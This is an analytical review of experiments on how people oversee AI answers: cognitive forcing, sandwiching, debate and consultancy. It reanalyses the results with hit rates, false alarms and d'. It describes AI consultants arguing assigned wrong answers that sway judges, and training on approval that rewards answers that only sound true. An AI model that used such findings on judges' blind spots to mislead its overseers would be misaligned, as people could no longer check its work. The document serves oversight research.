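Cognitive forcing means interrupting a quick judgement to make people think, for example by asking them why the AI might be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites earlier research in which asking this question significantly reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations. The interventions that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome.

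The fall in over-reliance could come from suspicion alone. The summary gives no false-alarm rates, so we can't tell whether forcing also improved discernment. Suppose forcing raises overseer A's hit rate from 40% to 50% and her false-alarm rate from 5% to 8%. Her over-reliance drops by 10 points, but her d' stays at about 1.4. With a 90%-accurate AI, her joint accuracy falls by about two points.

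Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer is a milder form of forcing. Fogliato and colleagues tested this with predictions of whether defendants would be re-arrested, and found no clear difference in accuracy, false positives or false negatives between people who answered first and people who saw the AI's prediction from the start. But a false negative here is any defendant who was re-arrested after a participant predicted otherwise, whether or not the AI made the same mistake, so the false negative rates don't show how often people caught the AI's errors.

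Guo and colleagues' reanalysis showed a difference that the original comparison had missed. People who answered before seeing the AI's prediction followed it at closer to the ideal rate, but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it. The best score available from always following a single source was also slightly higher in the group that saw the prediction at once, so equal accuracy did not mean that both groups had used their information equally well. Reliance seems to have changed even though accuracy did not, with no sign that people became more discerning. Guo and colleagues give the losses only in a graph, and without hit and false-alarm rates their reanalysis cannot settle whether people became better at spotting errors.

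There is even less evidence on training. Raees and Papangelis's list of common interventions includes no training course. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed more silent defects after seeing their first results, but they all received this feedback, so there was no untrained group for comparison. Without a false-alarm rate, it is also unclear whether they became better at finding defects or just more suspicious of the agent's code. To find out, a researcher would need to give the feedback to only half of the participants and record how often each group rejects or changes correct code.

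## Null results in scalable oversight experiments

In most of the experiments on explanations, people could have done the task without the AI. Research on scalable oversight is about how people can judge an AI that knows more than they do, such as one answering a contract law question for someone who has never studied law. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses a design called sandwiching, in which the AI is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get correct answers from the AI without expert help, and the researcher then checks those answers against an answer key.

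Three arrangements, or protocols, recur in this work:

- In debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 in the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie.
- In consultancy, a single AI argues for an answer that the researcher assigns to it, which is wrong half the time. The judge can usually question it.
- In open consultancy, a single AI argues for the answer it would choose anyway. This is closest to how people use a chatbot.

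Scalable oversight experiments usually measure how often the judge's final answers are correct, so their null results raise the same doubts as null results from experiments on explanations.

### Arguments for both answers

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments for *Confirmation bias* (2025). In the first, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. They gave a first answer, chatted with GPT-3.5 (an early OpenAI model), and then answered again. The researchers had already asked the model each question directly, and they call its answer the guess. They chose the questions so that the model's guess was wrong on exactly one of each person's four, and told participants only that the AI was right most of the time. Half of the participants also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the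 chat, much like a debate with one turn each.

| | Chat only | Chat and arguments for both answers |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Movement towards the AI's guess (log-odds) | 1.60 | 1.07 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.329 | 0.376 |

The arguments did not significantly increase people's gain in accuracy (p = 0.43), and the AI's guesses alone would have scored 0.75. But the comparison was imprecise. The 95% interval for the difference in final accuracy was about −2 to +10 points, and reliably detecting a four-point difference would take about 2,000 independent answers per group, while the study had 384. In an exploratory analysis, when the AI's guess was wrong, people who had read both arguments were right more often (p < 0.001).

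The published counts give hit and false-alarm rates for the two groups combined. Participants answered correctly on 72 of the 192 questions with a wrong guess, a hit rate of 37.5%. Their overall accuracy of 0.71 means about 545 correct answers out of 768, including about 473 on the 576 questions with a right guess. They therefore rejected about 18% of right guesses, which is the false-alarm rate. The hit rate was 2.1 times the false-alarm rate, but it would have to be more than 3 times as high to beat an AI that is right 75% of the time. Participants' d' was about 0.6.

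The better results when the AI's guess was wrong could mean that the arguments helped people recognise errors, or only that they made people trust the AI less. The changes in people's probabilities suggest a general loss of trust. People who read both arguments moved less towards the AI's guess overall, and the test of whether this effect depended on the guess being right was not significant (p = 0.48).

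The accuracy figures, however, suggest that a shifted criterion alone does not explain the result and that some gain in skill is likely. Each group faced 96 wrong guesses. If the p-value below 0.001 comes from an ordinary comparison of proportions, the 72 successes must have split 24 to 48 or more unevenly, which means hit rates of about 25% and 50%. Had d' stayed at 0.6, a rise that large would have increased false alarms from about 10% to 27% and lowered joint accuracy by almost seven points, but joint accuracy rose by four. This analysis was not planned in advance, and it relies on only one wrong guess per person.

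The label "AI wrong" was also unreliable. The researchers read the 72 conversations and found 20 in which the live model had supported the right answer, so these people could have succeeded by following it. Four people seemed to have entered the opposite of what they meant, one had consulted an outside source, one already knew the answer and six had learned nothing useful. In the other 40, people drew out contradictions, pieced the answer together from several replies, or did both. Without the 20 mislabelled cases, the hit rate is at most 52 of 172, or 30%, if the model kept supporting its wrong guess in every other conversation. Some false alarms may be mislabelled too, because the model could also have argued against a correct guess.

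The group with arguments had a worse Brier score, but this is weak evidence that its judgement was worse. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability a person states and what turns out to be true, and it depends on the AI's accuracy just as joint accuracy does. For example, of two people who cannot tell the AI's right guesses from its wrong ones, one might always give its answer a probability of 80% and the other 65%. The first person scores slightly better if the AI is right 75% of the time (0.19 against 0.20), but worse if it is right 60% of the time (0.28 against 0.24).

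### Guidelines for checking an answer

Recchia and colleagues avoided the labelling problem in their second experiment by using saved answers. They hired 106 freelancers to check GPT-4's written answers to 48 questions over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. The answers were right 75% of the time. Half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw a list of points to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help people verify its answer.

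Accuracy was 0.73 with the list and 0.74 without it (p = 0.19). The published standard deviations give a 95% interval for the difference of about −3 to +1 points. At 75% AI accuracy, one point of joint accuracy corresponds to four points of hit rate, so the list is unlikely to have raised the hit rate by more than about four points unless it also caused false alarms. There is also no sign that the list helped people catch more wrong answers but made up for it with more false alarms. Accuracy on wrong answers did not differ significantly with the list, and people who had it moved towards the AI's answer just as much when it was wrong, but less when it was right (p = 0.028).

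This null result holds up under the checks, at least for these guidelines and this set of errors. It is weaker evidence about guided checking in general, because experts judged only about 40% of the suggested points likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. In the first of two waves of participants, accuracy was lower with the guidelines (0.72) than without them (0.74; p = 0.027). In the second wave, the researchers paid $15 for each correct answer, and the difference disappeared.

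After researching online, people were on average more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Another ten people used web search alone and averaged 0.73, about the same as those who saw the AI's answers. Their scores had a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with 4 to 6 in the main groups, and two of the ten outscored all 106 main participants. People who mostly adopt the same AI's answers will get similar scores, which makes it hard to see who is good at checking. However, ten people are too few to conclude that the AI's answers didn't help.

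### A positive result with the same problem

Joint accuracy can also make oversight look better than it is. Bowman and colleagues let people chat freely with an Anthropic model about four-option questions from two datasets, MMLU and QuALITY. The MMLU questions were exam questions in many subjects, while the QuALITY questions were about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which participants could consult for five minutes.

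| | People alone | AI alone | AI alone, best prompting | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 57.2% | 57.2% | 65.6% | 75.4% |
| Stories | 48.6% | 59.2% | 66.9% | 76.8% |

People with the AI clearly beat both people alone and the AI alone, but each figure for people comes from only four participants. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth participant from each task. Without help, the one excluded from the exam questions scored 84%, and the one excluded from the stories scored 89%. Excluding them fits the sandwiching design, which needs people who know less than the AI, but it removes the people the AI was least likely to help. Participants also learned the right answer after every question, so they could work out when to trust the model.

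Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that people sent fewer messages on exam questions they got right (4.5 on average) than on those they got wrong (5.6). The difference was larger in a replication dataset (3.6 versus 5.8). They suggest that participants may have followed a simple rule of answering if they knew and otherwise accepting what the AI said. The pattern doesn't prove this, because hard questions could both take longer and produce more mistakes. On the stories, the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy.

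Simple arithmetic shows how far such a rule could go. Suppose a person knows the answer to a share s of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest. Her accuracy alone is s + (1 − s)/4, which equals 57.2% if s is 0.43. If she instead takes the AI's answer whenever she doesn't know, and her knowledge is unrelated to the AI's, her accuracy is

s + (1 − s)p

where p is the AI's accuracy. With p at 57.2%, this comes to 75.6%, almost exactly the observed 75.4%. On the stories, the rule gives 72% with the AI's plain accuracy and 77% with its best. The match may be partly luck, but it means that the results do not require anyone to have found a flaw in an answer to a question beyond their own knowledge.

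The rule's advantage over the AI alone is s(1 − p), or 18 points here. It would fall to 4 points if the AI were right 90% of the time and to less than 1 point at 98%. Separating hits from false alarms wouldn't reveal the problem, because a person who follows the rule rejects 43% of wrong answers and no correct ones. That is an excellent record on questions she can answer herself, but it doesn't measure how well she judges the AI's answers to questions she can't. To measure scalable oversight, a researcher needs questions that participants cannot answer alone.

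### From failed debates to successful ones

One way to get such questions is to ask about a story that the judge hasn't read. In 2022, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues published the first two debate experiments on the QuALITY stories, with human debaters and judges. The papers' titles state the results: *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions* and *Two-turn debate doesn't help humans answer hard reading comprehension questions*.

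A year later, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported a success on the same dataset. Nineteen people, most of them experienced debaters, took turns as debaters and judges. The judges could not see the story, only the arguments and short verified quotations, and they decided when to stop. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (p = 0.04). The researchers added consultancy after they had begun collecting debates, so the two conditions did not run entirely side by side.

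These results are compatible. Parrish and colleagues asked whether debate helps people at all, while Michael and colleagues asked whether it works better than a single unreliable adviser. The debates also differed in length. Judges in the later study could ask for more rounds, and in a quarter of the debates they got wrong, they had stopped after one round. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suggest another reason. Debate's advantage weakens when judges can see the passage, so part of its benefit may come from revealing hidden evidence rather than from better checking.

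Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between language models helped weaker judges who could not see the story being debated. Debate also beat consultancy in experiments by Kenton and colleagues, but when there was a source article, the model judges did best when they just read it.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether claims about the disease were true. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant. The judges were right in 70.1% of 448 debate sessions and 60.0% of 448 consultancy sessions (p < 0.01).

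### A consultant that is wrong half the time

Researchers assign the consultant a wrong answer half the time so that the judge starts with no reason to favour either answer. Michael and colleagues also describe it as a worst case of training an AI on human approval, which can reward answers that only sound true. This choice changes what the score measures. With p = 0.5, the formula for joint accuracy becomes

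J = 0.5 + (H − FA)/2

A judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%, and so does one who never believes it. Blind deference therefore doesn't raise the score, which weights caught errors and false alarms equally. It measures discernment better than the joint accuracy of a judge and an AI that is usually right, although the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate (H − FA) still depends somewhat on the judge's criterion.

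The published results give the following rates for people who heard from a single AI or human adviser. The last two columns compare the accuracy that signal detection theory predicts for a debate with the accuracy that researchers observed:

| | Adviser right | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | Joint accuracy | Predicted for debate | Observed in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia, first experiment | 75% | 38% | 18% | 0.6 | 71% | – | – |
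| Rahman | 49% | 37% | 16% | 0.7 | 60% | 68% | 70% |
| Michael, human consultants | 50% | 60% | 12% | 1.4 | 74% | 84% | 84% |
| Michael, AI consultants | 50% | 87% | 26% | 1.8 | 80% | 89% | 78% |

The top two rows have almost the same hit and false-alarm rates but differ by 11 points in joint accuracy. Nearly all of this gap comes from a difference in how often the adviser was right.

The prediction for debate follows from its format, because comparing two cases is easier than judging one. A judge in consultancy hears the case for one answer and decides whether to believe it, while a judge in debate hears the case for each answer and picks the more convincing one, as in the forced-choice design that Wixted describes. If her impressions of the two cases are independent and follow normal curves of equal width, she will be right with probability Φ(d'/√2), where Φ is the inverse of the function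 z.

For the human debaters, this formula predicts the observed 84%, and for Rahman's study it accounts for about 8 of the 10 points by which debate beat consultancy. Hearing both sides is part of what debate offers, so the benefit is real. But these results don't show that the debaters' rebuttals exposed lies, because two advisers who never responded to each other might have helped as much. A fairer comparison is double consultancy, in which a different consultant argues for each answer. Arnesen and colleagues tried it in 2024 and found it the strongest of their baselines, according to Recchia and colleagues.

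The AI debaters in the study by Michael and colleagues did worse than the formula predicts. Judges were right in 78% of AI debates and 80% of AI consultancies. The 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −15 to +10 points, so this null result is compatible with an advantage for debate nearly as large as the one with human debaters. The consultancy baseline was also unusually easy. When GPT-4 was assigned a wrong answer, it argued so badly that judges did better than when it was honest (87% versus 74%).

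If the consultant were right more often, judges could be more accurate with consultancy than with debate, even if they behaved the same way. At the rates in the table, this would happen once the consultant was right more than about 70% of the time in Rahman's study, and about 86% of the time with Michael's human consultants. The true thresholds would probably differ, because judges might respond differently to a more reliable consultant.

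### Correcting beliefs and protecting them

The most recent of these human studies also assigned the consultant an answer to argue for. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people which of two statements about a scientific or technological development was true, before and after an exchange with Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = 0.028) but did not change significantly with consultancy (51.3% to 48.8%, p = 1.0).

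The groups started ten points apart, so comparing their gains could be misleading. Their published percentages can be turned back into counts, which show what happened to people who started out right and to those who started out wrong:

| | Right at first and stayed right | Wrong at first and switched |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 34 of 38 (89%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
| Consultancy | 23 of 41 (56%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |

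Debate corrected wrong answers no more often than consultancy did. Its advantage was that people seldom abandoned right answers. Fewer people in the debate group started with a right answer, so fewer could benefit from this advantage, which lowered debate's final scores.

Rahman and colleagues found much the same. Among judges with mainstream views, 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies turned a right answer into a wrong one, while the rates of correcting wrong answers did not differ significantly at any level of initial confidence. The likely reason is that in the consultancy baseline, the AI argues for the wrong answer half of the time and nobody contradicts it. Of the judges who started with the right answer, only 49.3% kept it when the consultant argued for the wrong one, compared with 89.6% when the consultant was right. An AI that is usually right would mislead judges in this way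 less often, so debate would prevent fewer of these errors.

The final accuracy of 57.6% after debate is weak evidence by itself, because with 92 people it is compatible with guessing. But Carro and colleagues had two more groups who answered after reading a debate and before discussing it with others. Across all three groups, 324 people in total, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6% (95% interval for the final figure 53% to 64%), so people did learn something from the debates. It is less certain that they ended up more accurate than people did after consultancy, because the difference is about 10 points with an interval from −2 to +22.

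Confidence would have been a poor measure of accuracy here. It rose from 57% to 73% with consultancy, which did not improve accuracy, but only from 58% to 68% with debate.

### When the AI chooses its own answer

Open consultancy is a harder baseline for debate to beat because the AI chooses which answer to defend and is usually right. Kenton and colleagues compared it with open debate, in which a second AI argues against the first AI's choice. The first AI chose correctly on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. Judges were much more accurate with open debate when it chose wrongly, and slightly less accurate when it chose correctly. Overall, judges were more accurate with open consultancy on questions about a hidden article, and on the other tasks the strongest judge did about equally well with both.

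This resembles the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, where hearing both sides helped people when the AI was wrong but produced no clear overall gain. As before, part of the improvement could come from people being more willing to reject the AI's preferred answer, whether or not it is right.

Elasky and colleagues come closer to separating the two. Language models judged solutions to programming and logic problems after hearing either from the AI that wrote the solution alone or from both that AI and a critic, which was free to agree with it. The researchers did not use accuracy as an outcome because it rewards judges who always give the same verdict. In three of five pairings of models, the critic reduced the share of wrong solutions that judges endorsed by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while the share of correct solutions they rejected stayed roughly flat, which suggests better discernment.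 Leaving out the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so most of the help came from a single independent critique.

In the other two pairings, debate had no effect on the judges' scores. The critics were no better than the judges at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judges checked less once a critic had spoken. These two problems, rather than the metric, could plausibly explain the null results, but with only five pairings this is still a hypothesis.

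Nobody has yet shown the same benefit with people. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with any protocol than with open consultancy from a modern frontier model. The experiments by Rahman and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues don't test this, because both told the consultant which answer to argue for. A researcher could test it by collecting an AI's own wrong answers, mixing in enough correct ones to measure false alarms, and having people judge them with and without a critic. Reliably detecting a rise in the hit rate from 38% to 50% would take about 240 independent decisions on wrong answers per group, two and a half times as many as in the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues.
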